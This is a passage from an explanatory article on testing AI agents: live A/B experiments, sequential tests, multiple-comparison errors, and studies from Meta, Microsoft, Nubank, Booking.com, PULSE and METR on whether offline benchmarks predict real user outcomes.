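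The method also assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. When Chen and colleagues compared the two on all 15 features, the only sizeable difference was that people who gave ratings had sent more messages. This is reassuring, but the comparison can't show whether silent users would have given lower ratings in similar sessions. If the model overestimated their ratings by half a star in both arms, the estimated difference between the versions would still be right. But if the new version annoyed some customers so much that they left without rating it, the error would be larger in its arm, and more data wouldn't remove the bias.

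### Showing one user both versions

Running both versions on the same case makes an offline test more precise, and live experiments can sometimes do something similar. Search companies use interleaving, mixing the results of two ranking methods in one list to see which method's results people click. An agent's replies are harder to mix, but a writing or programming assistant can show the user two drafts side by side, one from each version, in random order.

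To detect that users choose the new version 55 percent of the time instead of 50, the team needs 2.8² × 0.25/0.05², or 784, choices. A small product can easily collect that many if its users don't mind being interrupted to choose.

However, the shop wants to know whether a customer's problem is solved, and a preference between two drafts is weaker evidence of that. A customer might choose the more confident draft and find out a week later that it was wrong. The method also fails when the agent takes actions, because the shop can't both issue and refuse the same refund.

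### When one arm affects the other

The simple comparison assumes that one customer's version has no influence on another customer's result. If the shop assigns each conversation to a version separately, the comparison also assumes that a customer's earlier conversation doesn't affect the next. An agent that keeps notes on its customers breaks this second assumption. The new version will sometimes work from the old version's notes, and the old version will benefit from the new version's better ones. This brings the results of the two arms closer together, so the experiment understates the effect. The shop can avoid most of this by assigning each customer to one version and keeping separate notes for each arm.

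Programming agents often share a workspace, so a bug from one agent can become a problem for a colleague's agent editing the same code. The team can keep colleagues in the same arm by assigning whole organisations, but this multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of users in each organisation and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. Suppose the 500,000 users in each arm belong to 1,000 organisations of 500 people. Even a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance by six and raises the smallest detectable effect from 0.26 to 0.63 points.

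This doesn't help if all customers depend on the same scarce resource. If the new version passes more conversations to the shop's human staff, customers in both arms will wait longer. The control's results will get worse too, which hides part of the damage. The shop could instead run a switchback experiment, switching all of its traffic between the two versions every few hours in random order. It would then compare periods instead of people, and there are far fewer periods.

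Differences between busy and quiet hours also add a lot of noise. In *CUPED on Steroids*, Pankratev and Arora (2026) reduce this noise by predicting each period's result from several earlier periods and the hour of the day. They tested the method on records of New York taxi trips, so it is unclear how much it would help with agents.

### Speed, novelty and new models

A new version of an agent may be better but slower, and the change in speed can itself affect an experiment's results. In Fin's delay experiment, slower answers raised the resolution rate by up to 2 points. Most of the increase came from customers who left without giving feedback, as Fin had expected. But the share who explicitly said that the answer had helped also rose, by 0.4 points with the longer delays, and two further experiments gave similar results. Tabacof's best guess is that people think a slower answer took more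 effort. Fin has made its agent faster anyway, because people dislike slow software.

An effect of 2 points could easily mask a real improvement or be mistaken for one. Suppose the shop's new model answers five seconds sooner than the old one and resolves 0.5 points more. The team adds a third arm, in which the new model waits five seconds before answering. If this arm resolves 1.5 points more than the control, better answers raised the resolution rate by 1.5 points and faster answers lowered it by 1 point. Fin now uses such an arm for many changes that make the agent faster. For changes that make it slower, Tabacof suggests subtracting the known effect of the delay, but this works only if that effect hasn't changed since Fin measured it.

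Users also react to a change because it is new. Regular users of a programming agent might try a new planning feature for a week and then ignore it, or they might need two weeks to learn to use it well. The average effect over a short experiment would then be a poor estimate of the long-term effect. The team can estimate the effect separately for each user's first, second and third week with the new version. These estimates will be less precise than the overall one, so they will be of little use in an experiment with few users.

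An outside company that provides the model can change it during an experiment. When both arms use that model, the comparison is still fair on any given day, but the final result averages the new prompt's effects on two different models. When only one arm uses it, the team can't separate the effect of its own change from that of the update. This is a practical problem for Fin, whose agent makes dozens of model calls, some of them to other companies' models. Where possible, a team should request a fixed version of the model and record which version handled each conversation.

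### Stopping early

Results arrive every day, but stopping as soon as the interval excludes zero makes a false positive more likely, because each check is another chance for random variation to look like an effect. If two versions are identical and the team checks five times at equal intervals, stopping at the first significant result, it will find a difference 14 percent of the time instead of the 5 percent expected from a single check. With 20 checks, the rate rises to 25 percent. This is one reason Fin calculates the sample size in advance.

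A sequential test lets the team check the results early without extra false alarms. In the simplest kind, the team plans a small number of checks and divides the 5 percent false-alarm rate among them. With four weekly checks, the team would stop early only if the *p*-value fell below 1.25 percent.

Other sequential tests let the team check the results as often as it likes. One such test can be pictured as a gambler who starts with one dollar and, each time a user chooses between two drafts, bets a tenth of the money on the new version. The money grows by 10 percent if the user chooses the new version and shrinks by 10 percent otherwise. If users have no preference, the game is fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the total after every choice and declare the new version better if it reaches 20 dollars. When users have no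 preference, the team will wrongly declare the new version better at most 5 percent of the time.

If users choose the new version 55 percent of the time, the gambler reaches the target after about 600 choices on average. If they choose it 52 percent of the time, the same bets lose money in the long run because they are too large for such a small advantage. Practical methods therefore combine bets of several sizes. At any given sample size, these methods give wider intervals than the ordinary one. No sequential test can make two days representative of a week, so if the busy shop stops on Tuesday evening, it will have no data on its weekend customers.

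### Many metrics and lucky winners

According to Tabacof, Fin runs between one and two dozen experiments at a time, each with many metrics. Twenty experiments with a dozen metrics each make 240 comparisons. If none of the changes did anything, about 12 of the comparisons would still be significant at the 5 percent level.

One remedy is to divide the 5 percent by the number of metrics. With 12 metrics, the threshold falls to about 0.4 percent, and the quiet shop's smallest detectable effect rises from 4.1 to 5.4 points. A team that declares one primary metric in advance avoids this loss of sensitivity. It shouldn't apply the stricter threshold to guardrail metrics, because that would make harm easier to miss. When several new versions share one control, they will all look good if the control happens to get unusually difficult customers.

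A significant result is also less convincing if most changes don't work. Suppose 20 of a team's 100 changes are real improvements and the other 80 have no effect. With 80 percent power, the team detects 16 of the improvements. It also gets about 2 false winners from the other 80, since 5 percent of them will appear significant by chance and half of those will look like improvements. About 2 of its 18 winners are therefore false. With only 30 percent power, it would detect 6 improvements and still get about 2 false winners, so a quarter of its winners would be false. Fin uses a stricter threshold than 5 percent for this reason, and sometimes repeats an experiment to confirm the result.

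Even when an improvement is real, a significant result usually overstates it. Suppose a new prompt truly adds 1 point at the quiet shop. With 2,000 users per arm, only an observed gain of at least 2.8 points is significant, so the team will detect the improvement only if chance inflates the estimate. This happens about 10 percent of the time, and the estimate then averages 3.5 points. The busy shop would detect the same effect almost every time and estimate it accurately. But it would also overstate an effect of 0.1 points, for which significant estimates would average 0.23 points.

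If the quiet shop adds up the gains from a year of winners, the total will therefore be far too high. The team can correct each estimate using what it knows about earlier changes. If their true effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, it can multiply a new estimate by 1²/(1² + 1.45²), where 1.45 is the estimate's standard error in points. A gain of 3.5 points then becomes about 1.1. The team could instead run a fresh experiment on the winner. The new estimate won't have this bias if the team reports it whatever the result. To measure the combined effect of a year's changes, the team could keep a small group of customers on the old version and compare them with everyone else.

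## Whether a product's offline scores predict its live results

The quiet shop would need about 11 months to detect a 1-point improvement in a live experiment, so its team would like to rely on the test set instead. This is reasonable only if changes that do better on the test set also tend to do better with customers. Cursor's search tool and Fin's new ranking model did better both offline and live, but a single change can't show whether a bigger offline gain usually brings a bigger live one. To find out, a company has to measure how well the offline differences of many changes predict their live effects. Booking.com, Meta, Microsoft and the bank Nubank have published such comparisons, with results ranging from no visible relation to a strong one.

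### Better models without more bookings

The oldest of these collections, *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019), predates language-model agents. It describes models that the travel agent Booking.com used to recommend places to stay, choose which reviews to show and guess whether a customer was planning a family trip. In 23 cases, the paper compares a model that had already succeeded in a randomised trial with a new model meant to replace it.

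Motohashi's slides about the paper, *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019), repeat its description of the method. The offline difference was the relative change in a standard measure of accuracy. For models that sort customers into two classes, the measure was the probability of ranking a random member of one class above a random member of the other. For models that rank items, it was the average of 1 divided by the position of the right item. The live effect was the relative change in a business metric, such as the share of visitors who book.

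Most of the new models did better offline, but Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1 between the offline and live differences. With only 23 data points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.3. The data are evidence against a strong positive relationship but are consistent with a modest one. They also combine two accuracy measures and many parts of the website, and a 1 percent gain in one may matter far more than in another.

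Bernardi and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. A product may have little value left to gain. Customers may find a very accurate prediction unsettling. A better model also tends to agree with the old one more often, so fewer customers see any difference. In Motohashi's example, the old model is right 80 percent of the time, and the new one corrects half of its errors but makes new ones in 5 percent of cases. The two models differ for only about 15 percent of customers.

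A model can also get better at the wrong thing. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was viewing. Customers clicked on them, presumably to compare them, but having so many choices made them less likely to book. The paper offers these reasons after the fact and doesn't measure how much each contributed. Its heading for the topic calls offline performance "just a health check". A more accurate model could also cancel out its own gains if it needs more computing time. In a separate experiment in the paper, Booking.com deliberately made its service about 30 percent slower, and bookings fell by about 0.5 percent.

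### A prediction in three links

Meta's collection is much larger and concerns an assistant that holds long conversations and uses tools. Li and colleagues assembled 489 comparisons from 27 live experiments. Each comparison pairs one new version with its control, so one experiment can supply many. The changes ranged from new checkpoints (saved stages of the model's training) to edits of the standing instructions. The live outcome was the change in users' engagement over seven days.

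The company wanted to predict this outcome before any user saw the new version. Li and colleagues describe the prediction as a chain with three links:

1. **The behavioural label.** Meta needed something in its logs that could stand in for engagement. It chose whether the user started a new session within six hours of the end of the last one.
2. **The classifier.** A language model learned from logged conversations to estimate the probability of such a return, given the conversation so far and the assistant's reply. It has to stay accurate on replies from new versions, which may be unlike any in the logs.
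3. **The cases and the calibration.** Both versions answer the same 4,832 cases, and the classifier scores the replies. A formula then converts the difference in average score into a predicted change in engagement.

The formula is a weighted sum of four quantities, all available before the live experiment. One is the difference in classifier scores. Another, the tier term, depends on whether the new version's model is in a higher capability tier than the control's, a lower one or the same one. Meta keeps the weights secret and officially names only the tier term, but measures of formatting and output length also appear in the appendix.

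A flaw in an early link carries through to the later ones. If users come back within six hours because the first answer was useless, even a perfect classifier will give useless answers high scores. Testing the assistant on more cases would make the scores more precise but wouldn't correct this. Li and colleagues tested only the final prediction, so their results don't show whether the label and the classifier are each sound.

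The formula gives a prediction, or "call", only when the evidence is fairly clear. Resampling the cases gives an interval around the predicted change. If the interval excludes zero, the call is that the new version is better or worse. Otherwise the formula abstains. In 286 of the earlier comparisons, the raw classifier score gave 18 calls in the wrong direction when every comparison required a call, but 8 when abstaining was allowed.

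A call counts as correct if the live experiment found a significant effect in the same direction. To summarise the calls, Li and colleagues use a measure called F1, which is

2 × correct calls / (all calls + all significant live effects)

It reaches 100 percent only if every call is correct and no significant live effect is missing from the calls.

### A test on 113 later comparisons

Meta fixed the formula and then applied it unchanged to later experiments. The main test covered 113 comparisons from eight experiments, with 68 significant live effects. The formula predicted an effect in 75 comparisons. Of these predictions, 58 were correct and none was in the wrong direction, which gives an F1 of 2 × 58/(75 + 68), or 81.1 percent. For the other 17, the live result was not significant, so some of them may have been right about a small effect. Using the raw classifier score instead gave an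 F1 of only 34.3 percent, with 31 predictions in the wrong direction.

| Comparisons | Predictor | Calls | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | Raw score | 72 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% |
| All 113 | Full formula | 75 | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |
| 35 between tiers | Raw score | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
| 35 between tiers | Full formula | 33 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
| 78 within a tier | Raw score | 40 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
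| 78 within a tier | Full formula | 42 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |

Almost all of the formula's advantage comes from comparisons between tiers, where the raw score was nearly always wrong. Meta had seen the same thing in a slightly earlier batch of 90 comparisons, 22 of them between tiers. In all 22, the classifier scored the new version higher than the control, but engagement then fell significantly. The formula's tier term corrected all 22 predictions. When Li and colleagues removed that term, all the errors came back, but the predictions stayed correct when they removed the classifier score instead.

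For changes between tiers, the formula therefore relied mainly on the results of Meta's earlier experiments with such changes. This information is useful, but it comes from the model's tier label, not from how the new version handled the 4,832 cases. However, with an error margin based on the earlier experiments, the tier term alone would not have been enough to decide anything in that batch.

Within a tier, the evidence is much weaker. The formula's F1 was only 3.7 points higher than the raw score's. When Li and colleagues resampled whole experiments, the difference ranged from 0 to 11.1 points, so the formula may add nothing. The formula's own F1 ranged from 5 to 89 percent, because the 78 comparisons came from only seven experiments. In the earlier batch, only one of 68 comparisons within a tier had a significant live effect. The formula missed it and predicted effects in 12 others.

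An F1 of 66.7 percent is also weaker than it may seem, because always guessing the more common direction scored 56.2 percent on the 286 earlier comparisons. More encouragingly, neither predictor predicted the wrong direction within a tier in either later batch. But comparisons in the same experiment can share a control, so the formula's 25 correct calls are weaker evidence than 25 independent successes would be.

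Meta mainly uses the prediction to choose which checkpoints deserve a live experiment and which standing instructions to try. Most of these choices are between versions in the same tier, like the shop's choice between two prompts, so the 66.7 percent figure is more relevant to them than the 81.1 percent. Meta computed every prediction before the experiment began, which is a strength of the study, but Li and colleagues decided to separate the tiers after seeing the results.

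### Selected cases and simulated turns

Li and colleagues also studied which cases best predict live effects. A language model searched past conversations for critical turns, where the next reply could change the user's progress and a strong assistant would probably answer differently from a weak one. A greeting scores low, while an ambiguous request in the middle of a long task scores high. The researchers then tested the highest-ranked cases against random ones from the same pool of 5,000, using 130 comparisons from six experiments.

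| Number of cases | F1, selected cases | F1, random cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.3% | 32.4% |
| 500 | 74.7% | 59.5% |
| 1,000 | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| 2,000 | 79.0% | 72.3% |
| 5,000 | 77.6% | 77.6% |

These scores give some credit for near misses, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. Selection helped most with small sets, so it should help a team with 500 cases. However, the pass rate on selected cases does not estimate the success rate in real use. The ranking also uses the rest of the logged conversation, so it may favour turns whose importance became clear only later.

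Continuing the conversation also helped. With 1,000 selected cases, scoring only the assistant's first reply gave an F1 of 68.2 percent. Having a simulated user continue each conversation for three more turns raised this to 81.9 percent, but with eight turns it was 76.2 percent. For the same number of scored replies, lengthening conversations improved F1 more than adding cases did. Scoring 250 conversations with three added turns gave 79.8 percent, while scoring the first reply in all 5,000 cases gave 77.6 percent and required five times as much scoring.

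The researchers chose the best number of turns using the same comparisons on which they report the result, which inflates it. On a broader set of 218 comparisons from 11 experiments, three simulated turns raised F1 by 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7. Better cases also did not fix the classifier's problem with tiers. On the batch in which the raw score got 22 comparisons backwards, the 1,000 selected cases with simulated turns produced 25 calls, all of them wrong.

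### Twenty experiments with a code editor

Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how engineers replaced three models with one, in two phases. As a developer types, the model predicts the next edit, which the developer accepts, dismisses or ignores. This is not a full agent, but the study is useful here because the engineers tested many versions of one product both offline and in live experiments. They tried 24 versions in live experiments, and 20 of these experiments ran to the end.

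The engineers had five offline benchmarks. The first replays recorded editing sessions and scores the model's suggestions against human-labelled examples. The second removes a piece of a program and tests whether the model can fill the gap. The third measures how often the model suggests each kind of edit, or none. The fourth, Pseudo-Online Evaluation, uses moments when a developer accepted a suggestion, rejected one or received none. An LLM judge sees that outcome when it assesses the model's new suggestion. The fifth is a set of 19 cases based on earlier failures.

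Microsoft reports correlations for 18 pairs of offline and live measures in each phase. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of pairs tested. This is only weak evidence that the benchmarks are useless, because each correlation is based on at most ten experiments. With ten experiments, a true correlation of 0.6 would be statistically significant less than half the time, even without the correction.

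The pseudo-online benchmark, which the engineers designed to anticipate live results, was the most promising. Versions with a higher ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections tended to have fewer dismissals in both phases, with rank correlations of −0.71 and −0.45. Other relationships were harder to interpret. When a version suggested no edit more often offline, users tended to keep slightly more of its code in the first phase and slightly less in the second. These correlations were small, so the change in sign may be due to chance.

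In the replayed sessions, higher scores correlated weakly with more accepted suggestions (0.25 in the first phase and 0.05 in the second) and strongly with more dismissed ones (0.84 and 0.60). The benchmark may partly measure how many suggestions a model makes. If so, a team that pursued a higher score could end up interrupting developers more often.

Tests of the final model show why a model's offline score isn't enough to predict a product's live results. Developers dismissed 12.24 percent more suggestions than with the old system when Microsoft changed only the model, but 10.06 percent fewer when it also made four changes to the editor. Both results are weak evidence, because their *p*-values of 0.049 and 0.045 are far above the corrected threshold of about 0.004 for an experiment with 12 metrics.

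Another comparison gives stronger evidence. Microsoft kept the model and three of the editor changes the same in both arms, and varied only whether the editor could show an ignored suggestion again in a different form. Preventing these repeats reduced dismissals by 22.4 percent, give or take 8.9, with a *p*-value that rounds to zero. The number of accepted suggestions didn't change significantly. A benchmark that tests the model alone would give both arms the same score. The shop could likewise miss the effects of its chat window if it tested only its agent's replies.

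### Large improvements to a weak agent

The most favourable result comes from *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that answers Nubank customers who ask where their new bank card is. The team tested about ten versions with real customers. Offline, LLM judges checked each version for failures such as not reissuing a card properly, ignoring the delivery data or writing replies that were too long.

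The live measure was a net promoter score, the percentage of customers who would warmly recommend the service minus the percentage who would not. Versions with fewer offline failures had higher scores. The two best versions had failure rates 20 to 25 percentage points lower than the first version, and the net promoter score rose by 37 points. Another version barely improved on the offline tests, and its net promoter score was about the same as before. As offline failures fell, more customers also solved their problem without a human, with a rise of 29 percentage points in the headline result. This makes it unlikely that the agent pleased customers merely by passing difficult cases to staff.

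However, there were only about ten data points, and the versions they represented differed greatly. The first version could only search help pages and transfer the customer to a human, while later ones could look up the delivery and send a new card. Almost any sensible test would rate an agent that can replace a lost card above one that can't, so the judges didn't need to be very accurate. On replies held back for checking, four of them agreed with human experts between 73 and 89 percent of the time. A judge that correctly labels 73 percent of good replies and 73 percent of bad ones shrinks a true difference to 46 percent of its size. A 25-point improvement would still be obvious, but a 3-point improvement would appear as only 1.4 points.

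The bank also used the judges' scores to decide which versions to drop before the live tests. Nobody knows whether customers would have liked those versions, so the study can't show how often the judges were wrong to reject one. The judges influenced the surviving versions too, because the team designed its changes to fix failures the judges had found.

Results from Nubank's other agents suggest that a given offline improvement doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in live satisfaction. An agent for overdue loans reduced its offline failures by only 3.5 points, yet satisfaction rose by 40 points. An agent for questions about credit limits cut two kinds of failure by 15 and 11 points, and satisfaction rose by 4.5 points. Forecasts based on the card-delivery results would have been far too low for the loan agent and too high for the credit-limit agent.

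### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement could arise even if offline scores were equally informative everywhere. Suppose that, across the shop's possible changes, the true offline differences and the true live effects have a correlation of 0.8. The team sees only estimates, with standard errors of 2.05 points for its 500 paired test cases and 1.45 points for a live experiment with 2,000 users per arm. The correlation between the estimates is

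0.8 × √(*A* × *B*)

where *A* is the share of the variance in the offline estimates that comes from real differences between changes, and *B* is the same share for the live estimates. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point both offline and live, *A* is 1/(1 + 2.05²), or 19 percent, and *B* is 1/(1 + 1.45²), or 32 percent. The expected correlation is then only 0.20.

| Standard deviation of true effects | 2,000 users per arm | 500,000 users per arm |
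|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 3 points | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 10 points | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The relation between the true values is the same in every cell of the table. Nubank's changes, with live effects of up to 37 points, belong near the bottom row. Booking.com was replacing models that already worked, and Microsoft aimed mainly to match its old system's quality with a simpler one, so both were probably nearer the top. In the top row, noise in the 500 test cases limits how much adding users helps. A team that knows how noisy its offline and live results are can also run the calculation backwards to estimate the true correlation.

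Screening narrows the spread further. Suppose an offline score has a correlation of 0.7 with live effects across all the changes a team could test. If the team runs live experiments only on the top fifth by offline score, the correlation among those changes will be about 0.42, because screening has already removed the worst changes and the rest are too similar for the score to separate well. Microsoft ran several rounds of offline tests on its versions before any live experiment, so its 20 experiments may understate how useful the benchmarks are for spotting bad versions.

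The changes being compared also have to be of the same kind. Suppose three new prompts gain 1, 2 and 3 points on the shop's test set and 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points live. Three new models gain 6, 7 and 8 points offline, but they are slower, and their live effects are −1, −0.5 and 0 points. Within each group, a higher offline score always goes with a better live result, but across all six changes the correlation is −0.69. Medical statisticians call it trial-level surrogacy when effects on a substitute measure predict effects on the real outcome across many trials. A score can have this property for the shop's prompts but not for a mixture of prompts and models.

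Mixing different kinds of change could explain part of Booking.com's result. Meta's formula also has to cover two kinds, changes within a tier and changes between tiers, so it needs the tier term to shift the prediction for changes between tiers.

Whether an offline score predicts live results depends on what it measures, as well as on noise and mixing. In a comparison on 157 pairs of versions, the raw score from Meta's classifier, which was trained on users' behaviour, had an F1 of 55.0 percent. Five other evaluators used at the company, some LLM judges and some rule-based checks, scored between 0 and 46.7 percent. The scores of the best two are approximate, and the classifier's lead over them could be due to chance. At Microsoft, better scores on the benchmark built from developers' past acceptances and rejections went with fewer dismissals in both phases, while better scores on the replayed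 sessions went with more dismissals. Accuracy at filling gaps in code correlated only weakly (0.07 to 0.36) with how much code developers kept.

But a score designed to predict the right outcome can still be badly wrong. Random noise would not make Meta's classifier predict the wrong direction 31 times out of 32, and those live effects were significant. Li and colleagues trace the errors to changes of tier but don't explain why the classifier made them. It may have learned to reward a feature of style that went with return visits in the logs but meant something else in a different model. The label may be another cause, since people also come back within six hours when the first answer didn't work.

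## Public benchmarks compared with real users

Meta, Microsoft and Nubank built their test sets to predict results in their own products. Public benchmarks such as SWE-bench are not designed for a particular product, but teams often consult them when choosing a model because the scores are free and cover most of the candidates. These teams assume that a higher score means a better agent for their own users. The best evidence on this assumption comes from programming tools.

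### Three changes to a programming agent

The largest study is PULSE, in which Chen and colleagues compared versions of OpenHands over more than 36,000 sessions with 15,000 users. Whenever the agent finished a piece of work, users saw a prompt for a rating from one to five stars. Nearly 1,000 people rated 1,747 sessions, about 5 percent of the total, and the ratings averaged 4.07 stars.

The researchers ran each comparison for two to three weeks. They compared Claude Sonnet 4 with its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and later with GPT-5. They also tested a visible task list, which the agent updated as it worked. In another test, they had the agent's memory summarise older parts of a conversation after 80 steps instead of 120, which they expected to save about half a cent per step. The table gives the change in satisfaction and its 95 percent interval, first from real ratings alone and then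 with predicted ratings added for the unrated sessions (prediction-powered inference).

| Change | Real ratings only | With predicted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | 5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| No plan to visible plan | 5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | 3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Memory setting | 3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | 5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) |

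Chen and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the software around it. Their summary reports effects of 6 to 8 percent for stronger models and under 3 percent for the other changes, which doesn't quite match these figures from their appendix. Based on real ratings alone, the visible plan produced a larger gain than the newer Claude model. They also conclude that the cheaper memory setting did not harm users, but the interval includes differences of up to 13 percent between the two settings.

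Users rated GPT-5 about 7 percent lower than Claude Sonnet 4, or a little over a quarter of a star, although GPT-5 did better on most benchmarks. This difference in ratings is the only one that is statistically significant on real ratings alone.

### Where users and benchmarks disagreed

Chen and colleagues sorted the sessions by task and matched each kind of task to a benchmark of similar work. Positive numbers in this table mean that GPT-5 did better.

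| Kind of task | Benchmark difference | Rating difference |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing failed automatic build checks | 28.9 | 24.1 |
| Writing tests | 21.8 | 4.0 |
| Writing code from scratch | 19.0 | −17.9 |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | 15.8 | −6.1 |
| Research | 14.6 | −7.8 |
| Fixing issues in existing code | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| Administrative tasks | −0.8 | −4.6 |

GPT-5 did better on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven kinds of task. The paper's abstract describes benchmark results and user preferences as anti-correlated. The paper gives the correlation as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the seven pairs of numbers in its table have a correlation of about +0.3. With so few pairs, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.9, so the study can't show whether a larger benchmark lead goes with a larger lead among users.

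The rating differences for each kind of task are imprecise too, since some kinds had as few as 35 ratings. Judging by the precision of the overall comparison, 35 ratings for each model would give an interval extending about 13 points either way. Users and benchmarks favoured different models on three kinds of task, and the rating difference exceeded this margin only for writing code from scratch.

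The mix of tasks probably explains much of the overall result. The seven rating differences average almost zero, so users who divided their time evenly among these tasks would have liked the two models about equally. But writing programs from scratch was one of the two most common uses of OpenHands, and users much preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for that task. A team whose users mostly repair failed builds could reach the opposite conclusion from the same data.

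Benchmark results matched users' preferences more closely for the two Claude models. Users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to its predecessor for all seven kinds of task, and it led on four of the benchmarks, tied on one and trailed on two. The correlation was about 0.6. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these results don't show which company's current model users would prefer.

### Who gives ratings, and for what

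Randomly assigning users to agents doesn't make the users who choose to leave ratings comparable. For example, if two agents both do well in 80 percent of sessions, and users think a good session deserves five stars and a bad one two, both agents should average 4.4 stars. Suppose 5 percent of the first agent's users leave a rating however the session went. The second agent gets ratings from 5 percent of disappointed users but only 3 percent of satisfied ones, perhaps because satisfied users got what they wanted and left. The second agent would then average 4.1 stars, and the gap between the two averages would be about as large as the one between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

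The percentages in the PULSE appendix correspond to 133 rated sessions with GPT-5 and 231 with Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues don't report how many sessions each model had in total, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 had fewer users or its users rated less often.

The rated sessions give mixed evidence about how well GPT-5 served users. Users sent it an average of 13.5 messages per session, compared with 19.2 for Claude Sonnet 4, and it pushed code to a repository in 45 percent of sessions instead of 61 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's users gave up earlier. Yet fewer of its sessions showed signs of a misunderstood request (18 against 28 percent) or unfinished work (35 against 46 percent). A language model looked for these signs in users' messages, so the rates could be lower partly because people who give up write fewer complaints. But a short session doesn't necessarily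 mean a frustrated user. Sessions with a visible plan also had about six fewer messages than the same Claude Sonnet 4 control sessions, and users rated them higher. The lower push rate is harder to interpret as success, although it may partly reflect how readily each model pushes code.

Ratings can also reflect an agent's manner or speed. Users rated the agent as soon as it stopped, often before they could have found a hidden bug. GPT-5 ran with a high reasoning setting, which probably made users wait longer. But success clearly mattered to some extent. When the researchers read 20 low-rated sessions, they found repeated failures, such as missing software and failed tests, that increasingly frustrated users. Across all rated sessions, though, the correlation between ratings and whether the agent pushed code was only 0.12.

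Collecting separate signals from users would help distinguish pleasant agents from accurate ones. Arena, which ranks models based on public use, now scores agents on whether users mark a task as successful, whether praise outnumbers complaints, and how well the agent acts on corrections. A model that is pleasant but often wrong should do better on praise than on task success.

### Votes on code suggestions

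Asking users to choose between two suggestions removes some of these difficulties. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave programmers a free code-editor extension that showed two code completions, each from a different model. Accepting one counted as a vote for it. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The extension waited until both suggestions were ready before showing them, so users couldn't simply choose the faster one.

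The ranking by votes was almost unrelated to the rankings on three static programming benchmarks, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.10. Its correlation with the programming section of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chat answers, was higher, at 0.62. These figures are also very uncertain. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.6 and 0.7, and some comparisons included only eight or nine models. There were only enough votes to divide the models into three tiers.

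Differences in the tasks could explain a real disagreement. Static benchmarks often use problems like those in programming competitions, but algorithm design made up only 18 percent of the work in Copilot Arena. When Chi and colleagues compared votes on website and server code with votes on algorithms, 28 head-to-head results shifted substantially. Only six did when they compared Python with other languages. Some of these shifts must be due to chance, since each pair of models had only about 260 votes on average.

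The votes also reflected the software around the models. Most chat models were poor at filling gaps in code until the researchers rewrote the prompts and processed the answers, which raised one model's score on an offline test from 7 to 49 percent. The public benchmarks had tested the models in a different setup. The study also covered short completions rather than agents, and its models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

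### Patches that pass the tests

A benchmark can use realistic tasks and still grade them too leniently. The research organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review 296 patches that agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have accepted only 68 percent of the human patches again.

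METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the benchmark scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests would not have been accepted into the project.

METR's margin of error does not include the uncertainty in the 68 percent figure, which comes from only 47 patches and could plausibly be anything from 55 to 81 percent. METR's published averages imply a benchmark score of about 58 percent and an unadjusted acceptance rate of about 23 percent. Dividing the acceptance rate by 0.55 raises it to about 42 percent, which is 16 points below the benchmark score. Dividing it by 0.81 raises it to about 28 percent, which is 30 points below. The gap is large in either case, but less certain than METR's margin of error indicates.

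Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. This could help explain why OpenHands users preferred Claude Sonnet 4, even if its manner played no part. However, METR reviewed other Claude models, and OpenHands users preferred GPT-5 for fixing issues in existing code, the task closest to SWE-bench.

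The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after the maintainer's comments, so METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 agent-written changes that popular projects had accepted, and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects.

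OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that the benchmark also has flawed tests, and gives evidence that some tasks had leaked into models' training data. OpenAI notes in a separate analysis that some tests are too strict. Together, these faults can make the benchmark underrate some agents and overrate others.

### Whether the tools save time

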